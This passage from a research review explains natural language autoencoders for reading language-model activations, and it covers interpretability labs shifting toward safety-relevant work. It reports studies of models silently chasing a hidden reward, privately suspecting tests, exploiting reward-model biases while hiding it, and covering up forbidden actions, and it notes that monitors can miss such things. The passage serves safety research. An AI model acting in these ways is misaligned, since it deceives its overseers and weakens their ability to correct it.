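Both models start as copies of the network under study, but the verbaliser can't initially interpret an activation in its prompt. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They first trained both models on these descriptions, and the system could then explain about 30–40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80 percent.

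Unlike a reporter trained on human answers, the verbaliser gets feedback from the activations. But the reward alone doesn't prevent the two modules from developing a private code, in which the explanations don't mean what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. A consistent swap, such as always writing "rabbit" for "mouse", could survive all three changes, so the explanations also need to be tested against known facts.

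The researchers ran five such tests, including one of whether explanations revealed user traits that were clear from the context. Performance improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only modestly. On a classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent.

They also tested whether the explanations described something the model used. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, had the reconstructor convert both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. This is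 good evidence that the explanation described something the model used, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

The explanations can also reveal beliefs that a model doesn't state. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts had explanations suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. But it missed much of the suspicion on a blackmail evaluation, where the model stated its suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and the explanations missed the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model stated it.

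An audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 provided a direct comparison with sparse autoencoders. The model's training included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. AI agents with different sets of tools then had to find the underlying cause of the model's behavior.

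Agents with natural language autoencoders could identify reward-model bias, the concept that connects the model's individual biases, without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any configuration. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. The comparison was not entirely even, because the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model and so had some knowledge of the training documents, while the sparse autoencoder learned only from generic text. The natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that the agents found.

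### Granularity in free text

A free-text explanation can mix levels of detail, mentioning Korean history, a particular dynasty and one of its kings, whereas a dictionary has to divide its subject in advance. In the natural language autoencoder, the researchers still set much of the level of detail through their instructions. They asked Opus 4.5 for the four or five most important features of each passage, with about 5 to 15 words for each, and the verbaliser's prompt also specifies four or five snippets. The explanations kept this style throughout training, and each one has to be under 500 tokens. A different format could plausibly give broader or narrower concepts for the same activation.

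The concepts we find also depend on the layer we examine. In the audit, descriptions from natural language autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models as a general theme. Descriptions from those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not the general theme. This may reflect a real difference between the layers, but someone who looked only at the later layer would have gotten a narrower account of what the model knew.

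The verbaliser's explanations often contain false claims about the text, and these did not become less common with training. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more reliable. A broad level of detail is therefore often the most trustworthy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes.

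This is a problem for worst-case questions. "Something is wrong with the security footage" may be more reliable than "the thief looped the recording", and may be enough to prompt an investigation. But if an explanation includes neither statement, that is only weak evidence that the predictor has not detected tampering, because the verbaliser might have used its limited space for something else. An explanation can also leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and a rare but important concept could be in that part.

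The researchers also trained verbalisers to answer specific questions, which makes them more like ARC's reporter. The verbalisers' scores changed by about 10 percent when the researchers reworded a question, and they sometimes gave confident but made-up answers. A direct question at least makes the level of detail explicit, but it also gives the model a cue for guessing a plausible answer.

The J-lens, described earlier, lists the tokens that a network's internal state makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping the activations at each layer, fitting a separate matrix to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. The new version more reliably identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But it still expresses those steps in tokens, so how the tokenizer splits text affects which concepts are easy to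 see.

### Changing priorities at the laboratories

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything in a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and now measures progress with empirical feedback. The first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested.

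Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team said it had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

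One of Lindsey's reasons is that it is getting harder to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

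These reasons would apply even if every network had canonical units, so the change in priorities is not evidence that such units don't exist. Some of the new work also needs a more complete set of concepts than the rest. Someone investigating a known incident can start with a rough explanation and check it against the transcript, the training data and further experiments. A monitor for deployed models has to recognise misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, so gaps in its concepts matter much more.
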